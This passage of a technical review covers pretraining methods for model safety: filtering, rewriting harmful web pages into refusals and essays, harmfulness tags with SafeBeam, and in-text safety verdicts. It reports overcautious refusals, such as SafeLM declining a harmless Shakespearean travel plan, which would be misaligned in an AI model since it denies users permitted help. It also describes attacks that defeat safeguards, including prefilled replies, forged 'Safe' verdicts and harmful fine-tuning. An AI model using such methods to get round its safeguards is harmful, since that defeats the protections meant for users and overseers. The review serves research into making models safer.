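The largest unfiltered model predicted the effects of mutations much better than the smallest. With filtering, this improvement was only 36% as large for viral proteins but 99% as large for other proteins. Maiwald and colleagues then restored almost all of the lost performance, using less than $80 of computing time even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a real obstacle for much larger models. They trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and they measured predictions about proteins rather than the ability to cause harm.

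The disagreement is largely about whether compute or data is the scarce resource. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good data would be the main obstacle for an attacker, and note that the harmless dataset and tests they relied on cost more than $200,000 to create. Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of data out of their estimate because most of the relevant protein data is public. The effects of filtering should therefore last longest when the removed knowledge is hard to find elsewhere. When it is easy to find, Maiwald and colleagues suggest also controlling access to the model or the data.

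Filtering also does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, their filtered models did well on questions they had otherwise failed. A published model with a search tool could therefore look up the removed information. A company that runs a model on its own servers could use this to its advantage by giving trusted researchers a version connected to a database of the removed material and withholding that database from everyone else.

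## Rewriting harmful text and adding refusals and moral explanations

A model that never trains on harmful text gets no practice at handling it well. Instead of deleting such text, developers can have another language model rewrite it as a careful explanation, a refusal or a short essay about what was wrong with it. Maini and colleagues built the fullest public example of this approach. They took web pages from FineWeb, a large public collection, scored them for harmfulness and treated each level of harm differently.

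### Scoring every page from 0 to 5

The researchers wrote a detailed rubric. A page gets the highest score that applies to any part of it.

| Score | Examples from the rubric | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No unsafe content | None |
| 1 | Mild swearing, mentions of alcohol | Rewriting with added context |
| 2 | Minor insults, medical advice without a disclaimer, brief mentions of political or religious beliefs | Rewriting with added context |
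| 3 | Stereotypes, moderate violence, brief mentions of weapons or crimes | Rewriting with added context |
| 4 | Slurs, conspiracy theories, extremist beliefs | Conversion to a refusal, then to an essay |
| 5 | Hate speech, threats, instructions for crimes, leaked personal details | Conversion to a refusal, then to an essay |

GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, scored a sample of pages. Two open models that learned or followed the same scale then handled the full collection. One was Qwen 2.5-7B, a language model that received the rubric as a prompt. The other was a text classifier with 137 million parameters, which the researchers fine-tuned on the sample and on toxic posts from 4chan and other sources. A page's final score is the higher of the two:

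$$s(x)=\max\big(s_{\text{Qwen}}(x),\;s_{\text{classifier}}(x)\big)$$

With this rule, either model can flag a page by itself, so the pair misses fewer harmful pages but flags more harmless ones. Of the test pages that GPT-4o-mini had scored 1 or higher, the pair caught 95.4%, Qwen alone caught 89.4%, and the classifier alone caught 77.5%. A profanity checker of the kind used to clean the Pile caught 3.1%.

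The pair was worse at recognising serious harm, giving a score of at least 3 to only 74.8% of the pages that deserved one. Many of the others presumably got a 1 or 2, so they would still be rewritten. False alarms also matter less here than in filtering, because rewriting adds unnecessary warnings to a harmless page instead of removing it.

### From a harmful page to a lesson

The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, to rewrite pages that scored 1 to 3. In the one example they published, the original page is a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. It notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs, then ends with text from a website's comment box. In the new version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that it shows a painful part of the country's history, connected to racism.

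The conversation between parent and child is one of a dozen formats, chosen at random for each page. Others include a podcast, a textbook chapter and a TED Talk. Nearly all the published prompts specify an audience of middle-school age. The prompts instruct the model to keep all the main ideas, explain why anything sensitive is sensitive, and make every sentence safe to read in isolation. When the researchers asked for a summary in early prompts, the rewrites lost important details. They got better results by asking for a script that a teacher could read aloud. The finished dataset, SafeWeb, has more than 100 billion tokens.

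Even the final prompts don't preserve facts reliably. The published excerpt of the Duluth conversation omits the year and the city, and the child mentions people hanging from trees, although the original caption doesn't mention trees.

For pages that scored 4 or 5, a language model instead turns the text into a dialogue in which a user makes a harmful request. The rubric's example of a 4 is a sentence that calls for overthrowing a corrupt government. In a dialogue based on that sentence, the user might ask for a leaflet urging people to storm the parliament. Following the prompt's instructions, the assistant would acknowledge the request without judging the user, decline, explain that people could get hurt, and perhaps offer to help with a petition. The researchers replaced "User" and "Assistant" with names and occupations to add variety. They called this dataset RefuseWeb.

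Llama then turns the dialogue into an article like those on educational websites. In this example, the article might be about peaceful ways to oppose a government. These articles form the Moral Education dataset. The prompt for this step contains only the dialogue, so any misunderstanding from the first step carries over into the article.

### Training and testing SafeLM

The researchers used these datasets to train SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They followed the published recipe for SmolLM2, a family of small open models. The recipe combines educational web pages with code, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. According to locuslab's model card, *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, they trained the model on 600 billion tokens.

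For comparison, they trained a model of the same size on the raw web pages. Both models then received the same post-training on ordinary conversations and two safety datasets, with refusals making up about 10% of the examples. The comparison therefore measures the effect of changing the pretraining when both models also receive standard post-training.

The researchers measured the attack success rate (ASR) at three points. They first tested the base models with harmful requests rephrased as unfinished text, because base models continue text and do not reliably follow instructions. After post-training, they tested the models with four standard collections of harmful requests, then repeated the test after fine-tuning the models on the GSM8K mathematics problems.

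| Pretraining data | Base model | After post-training | After fine-tuning on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw web pages | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Safe pages, rewrites, refusals and essays | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |

The paper's main result, a fall from 38.8% to about 8%, also depends on SafeBeam, which steers text generation away from passages the model itself would flag as unsafe. Without SafeBeam, the data changes reduced the rate after benign fine-tuning by about two fifths.

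Post-training made the two models look almost equally safe, and the difference reappeared only after both were fine-tuned on mathematics data. The baseline then lost nearly all the benefit of its safety training. Llama-2-7B-Chat lost far less when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it on the same dataset. The studies used different requests and judges, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the SafeLM baseline's post-training was unusually fragile. A developer whose post-training survives fine-tuning better may gain less from changing the pretraining data.

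### How much each kind of data helped

Maini and colleagues trained more models to separate the effects of the datasets, starting with only the pages that scored 0 and adding one dataset at a time. All figures are attack success rates after fine-tuning on mathematics.

| Pretraining data | ASR | Change from the row above, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web pages | 38.8% | |
| Pages that scored 0 only | 43.8% | +5.0 |
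| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| With refusals added | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| With moral essays added | 20.0% or 23.0% | −5.1 or −2.1 |

The paper gives two values for the last row, 20.0% in the discussion and 23.0% in the charts. The 23.0% figure is more likely to be correct because it also appears in the main results. The paper says the essays brought the largest gain, but with either value their gain is the smallest of the three.

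Rewriting has the largest effect in the table, but about half of that effect only offsets the damage from removing the original pages. The model trained on safe and rewritten pages improved by 5.2 points over the model trained on raw data. A developer who now trains on raw pages should expect this smaller gain from rewriting alone.

The order of the additions also affects how much credit each one gets. Let $A(S)$ be the attack success rate when the set of additions $S$ joins the safest pages. The credit for the essays is then

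$$A(\{\text{rewrites, refusals}\})-A(\{\text{rewrites, refusals, essays}\})$$

This is how much the essays help a model already trained on the other two datasets. They might have helped much more if they had been added first, since they cover much the same lessons as the refusals they came from.

The measured effects of rewriting and refusals also depend on the order in which they are added. Suppose refusals alone would have brought the rate from 43.8% down to 30%. Adding them first would show a drop of 13.8 points from refusals and a further 4.9 from rewriting, but the total would still be 18.7 points. Three datasets allow eight combinations, including none, and the researchers tested four of them. The experiment shows that adding all three datasets works better than using the safest pages alone, but it can't rank the datasets by their effect.

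The refusal dialogues also resemble both the safety examples in post-training and the requests in the test, so part of the improvement may come from more practice at refusing. Adding the same dialogues to the baseline's post-training would have tested this.

### Why the safest pages made the model less safe

Maini and colleagues argue that a model trained without unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. This fits the earlier finding that models trained with some 4chan posts were easier to detoxify. The model trained on the safest pages averaged 42.7% on nine standard benchmarks, compared with 42.8% for the model trained on raw data, so a loss of general ability does not explain their result.

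The threshold was also very strict. A page could fail if it contained the word "hell", if it briefly mentioned a religion, or if one of the two scoring models made a mistake. The filter therefore removed much ordinary writing about politics, medicine and history, along with anything dangerous. The result is evidence against training only on pages with no trace of sensitive content, but much weaker evidence against a narrow filter like the one for dangerous biology in *Deep Ignorance*.

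The 5-point difference could also be due to chance, since the researchers report no repeated pretraining runs. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, gives the result some support. Of the four training schedules compared, training on safe pages alone produced the least safe base model. None of the schedules used raw data, so the experiment confirms that the added datasets help, but not that filtering does harm.

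### General ability and excessive refusals

The added datasets barely changed the average benchmark score, which was 43.5% with rewriting and 42.9% with everything included. But a stable average is not very informative for models this small, because they score near chance on some benchmarks. They scored between 27% and 29% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge where guessing would give 25%. On CommonsenseQA, a five-option test of everyday reasoning, they all scored within about a point of the 20% that guessing would give.

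TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, is more useful here because the models did well enough on it to show a loss.

| Pretraining data | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web pages | 35.2% | 7.0% |
| Pages that scored 0 only | 34.6% | 5.7% |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.0% | 7.7% |
| With refusals and essays added | 33.3% | 4.7% |

Rewriting was partly meant to keep facts that filtering would discard. On TriviaQA, the model trained with rewritten pages did slightly worse than the one trained only on the safest pages. The difference may be due to chance, but the result is no evidence that rewriting preserved more factual knowledge. However, TriviaQA covers general trivia, and few of its questions are likely to concern the sensitive subjects that the filter removed.

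A model trained on so many refusals might also refuse harmless requests. The researchers tested this with 300 prompts from PHTest, a collection of harmless requests that sound harmful or concern controversial subjects. GPT-4o-mini classified each response as helpful, unhelpful, a partial refusal or a full refusal. For example, a partial refusal to a question about how to kill time at an airport might warn against killing time and then suggest a bookshop.

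On this test, the safety-pretrained model was at least as helpful as the baseline. The paper's introduction nevertheless mentions a modest loss of helpfulness from excessive refusals, without identifying the result. Sam and colleagues tested ordinary requests from the Alpaca dataset and found slightly fewer refusals when the new data was added early in training. With SafeBeam, adding the data early led to slightly more refusals, but the model was more helpful when it did answer. The evidence so far, all from one research group and one model size, suggests that the data alone causes little over-refusal.

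### A rewrite can keep the dangerous fact

Rewriting changes how a text presents a dangerous fact, but it may leave the fact in place. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University show experimentally how this can make rewriting worse than filtering. They created an artificial world of drugs and their effects, in which they controlled everything the models learned. A user may ask what a drug does, even if the effect is harmful, because patients need to know about side effects. Only the reverse question, which drug would cause a particular harm, counts as dangerous.

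The researchers trained models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of text about this world. One version of the text left out all answers to the dangerous question, another reworded them to describe the outcome as dangerous behaviour, and a third removed every mention of a harmful effect. After post-training, all the models refused direct requests for harm, so the researchers tried benign fine-tuning and, separately, supplying the first word or marker of an answer.

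| Treatment of dangerous text | ASR, answer already begun | ASR, after benign fine-tuning | Accuracy on safe questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing answers to the dangerous question | 30.6% | 43.2% | 73.5% |
| Rewriting those answers | 43.0% | 62.0% | |
| Removing every mention of harmful effects | Near 0% | Near 0% | 53.9% |

Filtering did not solve the problem because a model that knows that drug B causes heart failure can work out the answer to the reverse question, which drug causes heart failure. Rewriting stated the link between the drug and the harm directly and added a warning, but the model no longer gave the warning after fine-tuning.

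This result is compatible with the gains in SafeLM. In the artificial world, naming the right drug is enough to do harm, so any text that preserves the connection helps an attacker. Much of the harm in the SafeLM tests, such as writing propaganda or mocking overweight people, depends more on a model's willingness than on secret knowledge. The artificial rewrites also came from fixed templates, with no refusals or moral essays alongside them. Rewriting seems better suited to changing a model's attitude to a subject than to preventing it from learning instructions for a weapon.

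Nobody appears to have repeated the SafeLM ablation independently, but Li, Tang and colleagues tested the released model. It refused nearly all direct harmful requests. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, however, it complied with more than 75% of such requests, as did a model with ordinary pretraining. SafeLM's better resistance to accidental damage from fine-tuning on mathematics problems did not extend to deliberate attacks.

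A more limited kind of rewriting changes only the offensive passages. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) uses a language model to find toxic phrases in a dataset and replace them with wording that keeps the meaning. This method reduced the probability that GPT2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced toxic text from 0.42 to 0.18. Because GPT2-XL already existed, the result probably reflects further training on the cleaned text rather than pretraining from scratch.

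### Who writes the lessons

Automatic systems made nearly every judgement in the SafeLM study, from scoring the pages to grading the answers. The classifier that judged harmful answers was not one of the two models that scored the training pages, so the study avoids one weakness of the 2023 comparison. But the classifier was instructed to ignore vague or very short answers. A small model that complies with a request for help with a crime but writes something useless may therefore count as safe, while a more capable model that complied as readily would not.

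The researchers also counted certain harmful phrases in the data and found far fewer after rewriting. However, their list includes "suicide hotline" and "medical record", which are at least as likely to appear in helpful text as in harmful text. The count is a rough guide to subject matter but weak evidence of whether a page is harmful.

The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B to write the rewrites and the moral essays, though they had rejected it as a scorer because it misjudged some texts. One article jokingly described the sun as a "massive glowing ball" sending out radiation, then introduced a student's robotic sunglasses. Llama gave it a 4 for suggesting self-harm and radiation exposure. The model may also have misread difficult pages when writing about them, and so drawn the wrong lessons. The researchers compared outputs from several models while developing the prompts, but they report no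 human check of the finished datasets.

The prompts also determine which values the model learns. The rubric rates a call to overthrow a government as clearly unsafe, whatever the government has done, and even a passing mention of religious belief as slightly unsafe. If the scoring models are biased against text about minorities, as toxicity classifiers are, a harmless page about gay people could be rewritten to explain why the subject is sensitive. The model could then learn that such pages need a warning, whereas filtering would only keep it from learning about them.

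The researchers published the prompts, so outsiders can inspect and criticise these choices. Changing them is much harder, because a developer who disagrees with a rule has to regenerate the affected text and repeat the pretraining, whereas a change in post-training can start from the existing base model. For a model of SafeLM's size, each pretraining run took Sam and colleagues six or seven days on 32 high-end processors.

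Preparing the data also takes a lot of compute relative to training, at least for small models. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, and reading or writing a token takes about 2. Scoring a token with Qwen therefore takes about 14 billion operations, while training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on it takes about 10 billion. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the same scoring would add only about 3% to the training compute, but no one has published an ablation at that scale to test whether the method still helps.

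## Teaching the model to flag unsafe text as it writes

In conditional training, the label comes before the text and guides what the model writes next. A developer can instead put the label inside or after the text, so that the model learns to classify what it has just read. When the model later writes something unsafe, it should predict the same label, and the developer can use that prediction to pick a different continuation or end the reply.

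If $v^i$ is a verdict placed after segment $x^i$, the objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{verdict}}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{|x|}\Big[\log \pi_\theta(x^i\mid x^{<i},v^{<i})+\log \pi_\theta(v^i\mid x^{\le i},v^{<i})\Big]$$

Conditional training also has a term for predicting the label, but the label comes before the segment, so the model has to predict it without the text. In the forum post about the library, it would have to predict that an insult was coming. When the label comes at the end, the model only has to detect an insult that is already in the text.

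The training objective must also include the label. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a method that puts a special token before hazardous sentences in biology texts but leaves the token out of the objective. A model trained this way learns what kind of text follows the token but doesn't learn to produce the token, so it can't use it to flag hazardous text.

### Tags scattered through unsafe text

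SafeLM, the model trained on rewritten web pages, refusals and moral essays, was also trained to flag unsafe text. Maini and colleagues inserted a harmfulness tag, a special token meaning "potentially unsafe content", at random positions in text that their scorers had flagged as unsafe. The number of tags was 5% of the text's length. Safe text never contains the tag. The model learns to predict the tag like any other token.

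Because the positions are random, the probability of the tag shows how strongly the model suspects that the text is unsafe. For a perfectly trained model that has seen no tag so far, it would be roughly

$$\pi_\theta(\tau\mid y)\approx 0.05\times p(\text{unsafe}\mid y)$$

where $\tau$ is the tag and $y$ is the text up to this point. A tag probability of 1% then means about a 20% chance that the text is unsafe.

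Random placement makes this a crude form of training. Li, Tang and colleagues point out that a tag may come before the harmful passage it is meant to mark. The first tag appears after about 20 tokens on average, and since safe text has none, it proves that the rest of the text is unsafe. The model can then predict all the later tags without judging the content. An unsafe passage has only a 0.6% chance of running for 100 tokens without a tag ($0.95^{100}$), so a well-trained model should treat a long untagged reply as evidence of safety.

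Maini and colleagues tried tagging 3%, 5% and 10% of positions, and 5% gave the lowest attack success rate. They see 5% as a compromise between too weak a signal and one that crowds out the text.

### One step of SafeBeam

SafeBeam uses the tag during generation. It modifies beam search, which develops several partial replies, or beams, in parallel. At each step, beam search extends every beam with its most likely next tokens and keeps the extended beams with the highest total log-probability. Before this selection, SafeBeam computes the probability that the tag would come next in each extended beam and discards the half with the highest tag probability. It then chooses among the rest by log-probability.

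Suppose a model is writing a note to a noisy neighbour and keeps two beams, "You are" with a log-probability of −1.0 and "Could you" with −1.6. Each beam gets three possible next words. The numbers are illustrative.

| Candidate | Probability of the new word | Total log-probability | Probability of the tag next | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You are an | 0.40 | −1.92 | 2.0% | Discarded as risky |
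| You are too | 0.25 | −2.39 | 0.4% | Kept |
| You are always | 0.10 | −3.30 | 0.9% | Discarded as risky |
| Could you please | 0.50 | −2.29 | 0.1% | Kept |
| Could you shut | 0.20 | −3.21 | 1.5% | Discarded as risky |
| Could you turn | 0.15 | −3.50 | 0.1% | Discarded as less likely |

Ordinary beam search would have kept both "You are an", the most likely candidate, and "Could you please". SafeBeam drops "You are an" before any insult appears, because the model predicts unsafe text after those words.

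The rule compares candidates only with one another, so it always keeps three of the six and discards the other three, even if all six are polite or all six are abusive. An advantage of this comparison is that all candidates are equally long, so the misleading effect of a long untagged reply is much the same for each. The model may still produce the tag while writing a reply. Sam and colleagues end the reply at that point and suggest that a service could show the user a standard refusal instead.

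SafeBeam takes much more compute than ordinary sampling, which runs the model once per token. Sam and colleagues used 10 beams. To have 10 left after discarding half, the program needs at least 20 candidates at every step, and it has to run the model on each one.

### What the tags did and what the search did

SafeBeam lowered the safety-pretrained model's attack success rate from 28.8% to 11.6% before post-training, and from 0.7% to zero after it. After benign fine-tuning on mathematics, the rate was 8.3% with SafeBeam and 23.0% with the data changes alone, though Maini and colleagues also give 20.0% for the latter.

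This last drop is larger than the one from any single dataset that Maini and colleagues added, but it combines the effects of training on tags and of generating text differently. Li and colleagues describe the tags as much less effective without SafeBeam, and anyone who runs the model with ordinary sampling loses that protection. It is also unclear how much of the drop is due to the tags, because beam search favours the most probable reply, which may well be a refusal if the model has had safety training. The published comparison doesn't include a run of ordinary beam search without the tag check, which would have measured this effect.

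To see how tags affected the model's internal state, Sam and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted inputs, to tell safe from unsafe web pages using that state. It separated the two more cleanly in models pretrained with tags. This is close to inevitable in the final layer, because the model computes the tag's raw score as a weighted sum of that layer's values. The result confirms that the model learned to predict the tag, but not that it became less likely to write harmful text.

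Maini and colleagues also asked whether the tags need to be in the pretraining data. They took a model with ordinary pretraining and added tags only when fine-tuning it to follow instructions. After further fine-tuning on mathematics, its attack success rate was about 30%, nearly four times that of the model with tags in pretraining. (That model had tags in both stages, since about 10% of the tagged examples from one safety dataset went into its post-training.)

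The comparison overstates the value of early tags, because the model with late tags was also pretrained without the rewritten pages, refusals or essays. Ordinary pretraining without any tags led to a rate of 38.8%, so late tags cut the rate by a little under a quarter. If they had the same proportional effect on a model with the improved data, they would lower its rate from 23.0% to about 18%. By this rough estimate, tagging during pretraining is still better, but by about 10 percentage points rather than 22.

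### A verdict after every segment

Li and colleagues replaced the random tags with regular ones in a method they call Safety Reflection Pretraining. They split each document at sentence boundaries into segments of up to a few hundred tokens. After each segment they insert a short verdict, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category such as "Violent". An unsafe verdict is followed by the token that normally ends a text, which teaches the model to stop after labeling its own writing unsafe. The verdicts come from Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a safety classifier with 0.6 billion parameters.

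Post-training has to use the same format. Each example answer begins with a verdict on the user's request, includes more verdicts at regular intervals, and ends with a final one. When the model generates text, it writes its own verdicts in the reply, so the method works with ordinary sampling and needs no search.

The method also limits the harm a reply can do after it becomes unsafe. In one published example, an attacker wrote the start of the model's answer to a question about breaking into a car. The model completed the sentence with something meaningless about plastic parts, wrote the verdict "Unsafe: Non-violent Illegal Acts" and stopped. The user still gets whatever the model writes before the first verdict, so shorter segments should be safer.

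A test on smaller models with 360 million parameters supports this. Attacks that supplied the beginning of a harmful reply succeeded 21.2% of the time with a verdict at least every 100 words, 27.0% at 200 words, and 39.4% at 300. The rate was lower at 1,000 words (33.0%) than at 300, so success did not rise steadily with the interval, but 100 words also worked best against the other attacks tested.

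### Unsafe behaviour inferred from safe data

The main argument for teaching a model to check its own output is that nobody can remove everything it might use to infer something harmful. Li and colleagues built MedSafetyWorld, the artificial world of drugs and effects, to demonstrate this. It contains 10,000 invented drugs, such as glynervoxil, and 1,500 outcomes, some of them harmful. Its simpler version has 20,000 links from a single drug to an outcome and 6,000 from a pair of drugs to an outcome.

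The training text can state each link in either direction, from drug to outcome or from outcome to drug. Only statements that go from a harmful outcome to the drug that causes it count as unsafe. Filtering out these statements did not stop the model from inferring them, presumably because statements about safe outcomes had taught it to reason from effect to cause.

The researchers then kept the filtered text and added verdicts to it. The attack success rate fell from 30.6% to 7.6% when the attacker supplied the beginning of the reply, and from 43.2% to 2.2% after benign fine-tuning. Accuracy on legitimate questions was 75.0%, slightly better than with filtering alone.

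One attack started the reply with a forged "Safe" verdict, which is an obvious weak point of the method. This attack succeeded 44.2% of the time when only the post-training data had verdicts, and 7.6% of the time when the pretraining data had them too. In a harder version of the world, the model has to combine several facts, because two drugs each change something in the body and the two changes together produce the outcome. There, adding verdicts to pretraining reduced the attack's success rate from 64.2% to 16.8%.

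Two of the comparisons are less favourable than they look. The 2.2% figure after fine-tuning matches a run in which the researchers mixed some of the original post-training data into the fine-tuning data. It is unclear whether they did the same for the filtered model, which scored 43.2%. The stricter filter, which removed every mention of a harmful outcome, lowered general accuracy from 73.5% to 53.9%, partly because the test included questions about those outcomes. If a model answered all three kinds of legitimate question equally well and then could no longer answer one kind at all, its accuracy would fall from 73.5% to 49%. The loss still matters because patients need to know about side effects, but it doesn't mean that the filter damaged the model's knowledge of other subjects.

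MedSafetyWorld shows that filtering out dangerous statements can leave a dangerous ability intact, but it doesn't show how often this happens with real text. In *Deep Ignorance*, removing a whole subject kept models at chance level on questions about it, much as the stricter filter did in MedSafetyWorld. The artificial world also has exact rules for what is harmful, so its labels contain no mistakes, whereas a classifier that labels web pages makes many.

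### Attacks on models trained on real text

For their main experiment, Li and colleagues pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, then fine-tuned them on a general instruction dataset that included standard safety examples. All the models refused nearly all direct requests for harm, so the researchers tried two stronger attacks. One supplied the first 20 characters of a harmful reply. The other used automated search to find a string of text that makes compliance more likely, and added it to the request. They tested this second attack on two collections of harmful requests, and GPT-5.4-mini judged whether the replies complied.

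| Where the verdicts appear | Reply already begun | Searched text, DirectHarm4 requests | Searched text, AdvBench requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.2% | 21.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 22.4% | 60.2% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Both | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| SafeLM, for comparison | 60.9% | 24.9% | 23.6% |

(The paper also reports slightly different values for the same tests, for instance 6.4% and not 7.5% for the full method.)

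Using verdicts in both pretraining and post-training more than halved the success rate of the first attack compared with using them only in post-training. However, about four fifths of the total improvement on that attack came from post-training. Verdicts used only in pretraining worked in the base model, which continued 2.9% of harmful openings, compared with 9.9% for a base model trained without verdicts. They gave no protection after ordinary post-training, which apparently taught the model to answer without verdicts.

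SafeLM did about as badly as the model without verdicts, even though it was trained on rewritten data and six times as many tokens. The comparison does not appear to have used SafeBeam, so it provides little evidence about SafeLM's tags. It does suggest that improved data alone leaves a model vulnerable to an attacker who controls the first words of a reply.

Pretraining with verdicts helped mostly because it made the model better at recognising harmful answers. Li and colleagues had the models classify requests and replies from four safety benchmarks.

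| Text to classify | Verdicts in post-training only | Verdicts in both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies recognised | 61.0% | 87.6% |
| Safe replies recognised | 98.6% | 93.9% |
| Unsafe requests recognised | 86.8% | 95.0% |
| Safe requests recognised | 65.9% | 55.7% |

The extra training made the model much better at recognising unsafe replies, which it must do in order to stop itself from continuing them. On requests, the training mainly made the model more likely to answer "unsafe". It labelled 44% of the safe requests unsafe, although many of these come from benchmarks of safe requests written to sound dangerous.

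This suspicion did not make the model less helpful with ordinary requests. On 300 such requests from the Alpaca dataset, the model with verdicts was helpful 96.0% of the time, against 93.7% for the one without. It averaged 46.8% on six tests of general knowledge and language understanding, less than a point below the other model, and followed precise instructions about equally well. SafeLM was helpful only 88.7% of the time. It refused to write a travel plan for Japan in Shakespearean style, saying this would not be culturally appropriate. Its developers had found no increase in such refusals, so whether refusal data makes a model overcautious is less certain than their results suggest.

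### Forgetting to give a verdict

Fine-tuning is a harder test because the new data normally contains no verdicts. The researchers fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems in three ways: on the problems alone, with 200 randomly chosen post-training examples mixed in (about 3% of the data), and with verdicts added to the problems and their solutions. The table gives attack success rates on direct harmful requests after fine-tuning.

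| Model | Mathematics alone | With 200 earlier examples | With verdicts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verdicts | 17.2% | 0.5% | 25.8% |
| SafeLM | 56.0% | 8.3% | 55.9% |
| Verdicts in post-training only | 60.1% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Verdicts in both stages | 41.4% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

With mathematics alone, the model with verdicts in both stages became much less safe than the one that had never seen any. Perhaps its refusals had come to depend on writing a verdict first, so it refused less often once it lost that habit. Pretraining with verdicts made the habit more durable but did not make up for this dependence.

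The other two columns show that the loss can be prevented, but mostly by methods that don't require changing pretraining. Mixing in 200 earlier examples brought even the model without verdicts down to 0.5%. Adding verdicts to the fine-tuning data worked almost as well for the model first trained on them in post-training as for the one trained on them from the start.

The same is true of deliberate attacks. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the model with verdicts in both stages complied with 80.5% of harmful requests, and the model without verdicts complied with 83.7%. When the researchers added verdicts to the harmful examples, the rate fell to almost zero for every model, including those that had not previously been trained on verdicts, because each example now trained the model to flag the content and stop. A company can add these verdicts itself when customers fine-tune a model on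 its servers, but it can't control the data others use once it has published the parameters.

Li and colleagues tried to make the habit of flagging unsafe text harder to lose. They added to each verdict a short hint about what the next segment would say, so that the model would rely on these insertions when writing. With this change, the success rate of attacks that supply the start of a reply fell to 0.3%. But after the model was fine-tuned on mathematics without verdicts, the success rate of attacks using direct requests rose from zero to 33.5%. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not yet protect openly published models.

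### Costs and the quality of the labels

At about five tokens for every 100 words, the verdicts would lengthen the training text and the model's replies by roughly 4%. Producing them takes far more compute than that suggests. The researchers' labelling system, which could also write the hints, needed about 3,200 hours on Nvidia H200 processors for 100 billion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb for training compute, pretraining the model itself would take around 700 such hours at 40% of the processors' peak speed. The labels are reusable, and the compute needed to produce them does not grow with the size of the model, so this matters much less for a large developer than for a small one.

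A greater concern is that every verdict comes from a single small classifier, Qwen3Guard, and the model learns its mistakes along with its correct judgements. In the researchers' tests, Qwen3Guard recognised 96.4% of safe replies and 91.3% of unsafe ones, compared with 70.1% of unsafe replies for a general language model with 8 billion parameters. But it recognised only 62.6% of safe requests, and the model trained on its verdicts has the same bias towards judging requests unsafe.

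Even a low error rate matters when most text is harmless. Suppose 1% of the segments in a dataset are unsafe and the classifier performs as it did on replies. It would correctly flag 0.9% of all segments and wrongly flag 3.6%, so four out of five flags would be wrong. The true share of wrong flags is probably lower, because ordinary web pages are easier to judge than benchmark questions. But each wrong flag teaches the model to break off partway through harmless text. If the classifier is too quick to flag text containing certain words, as older toxicity classifiers were with "gay", the model may learn to stop whenever those words appear.

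A company that runs its own model could also use the classifier directly, checking each part of a reply before the user sees it. Qwen3Guard recognises unsafe replies slightly better than the model it helped to train (91.3% against 87.6%), and fine-tuning the main model does not affect a separate classifier. Li and colleagues do not appear to have compared their method with this alternative. Built-in verdicts save the company from running a second model, and they remain part of the model if the company publishes its parameters, but anybody can then remove them by fine-tuning the model on text without verdicts.

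## Rewarding truthful and safe continuations during pretraining

The methods described so far mostly target insults, personal details and help with crimes, and rarely target falsehood. A false sentence can be as fluent and polite as a true one, so a scorer needs that library's hours to determine whether "The library opens at nine" is true.

A large post-trained language model stores many more facts than a small classifier, so it could serve as a judge of truth. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, tested three such models on 200 passages of SlimPajama, a cleaned collection of mostly web text. The judges classified each passage's continuation as containing no hallucination (a false statement presented as fact), a possible one or a definite one.

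The judges' verdicts differed widely. Llama 3 70B cleared 81% of the continuations written by a language model, while GPT-4o, given the same instructions and continuations, cleared 18.5%. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, found definite falsehoods in 21% of the original passages, while GPT-4o found them in 2%. The verdicts also depended on the instructions, with GPT-4o finding definite falsehoods in 94% of the model-written continuations under the strictest version and 44% under the most lenient. The researchers concluded that the judges did better when they could compare a continuation with the original text.

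### One step of the training loop

The first part of the paper, by a team at Meta, describes Self-Improving Pretraining, in which a post-trained model grades what a new model writes while the new model is still in pretraining. (Reward-weighted regression also uses grades, but only for text that already exists.) Each step has four parts:

1. The program takes a passage from the training data and splits it into a prefix and a suffix, which is the next 128 tokens.
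2. It collects candidate continuations of the prefix. These can include the original suffix, a rewritten version from another model, and up to 16 attempts by the model in training.
3. The judge scores the candidates.
4. The program uses the scores to pick a preferred and a rejected continuation, and updates the model with DPO.

The judge works differently for each goal. To score safety, it needs only the continuation. To score factuality, it also receives the prefix and the original suffix, which its instructions tell it to assume is accurate. For this goal the candidates were all the model's own attempts. If $y$ is one of $K$ attempts, $p$ the prefix and $s$ the original suffix, its total score is

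$$R(y)=J_{\text{fact}}(y\mid p,s)+\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{y'\neq y}\mathbf{1}[y\text{ beats }y']$$

$J_{\text{fact}}$ is 1 for no hallucination, 0.5 for a possible one and 0 for a definite one. The second term measures quality as the share of the other attempts that $y$ beats in one-to-one comparisons. An illustrative example with four attempts at continuing the prefix "Napoleon's army entered Russia in" shows why both terms matter.

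| Attempt | Factuality | Quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1812 and reached Moscow in September. | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1815, soon after his defeat at Waterloo. | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
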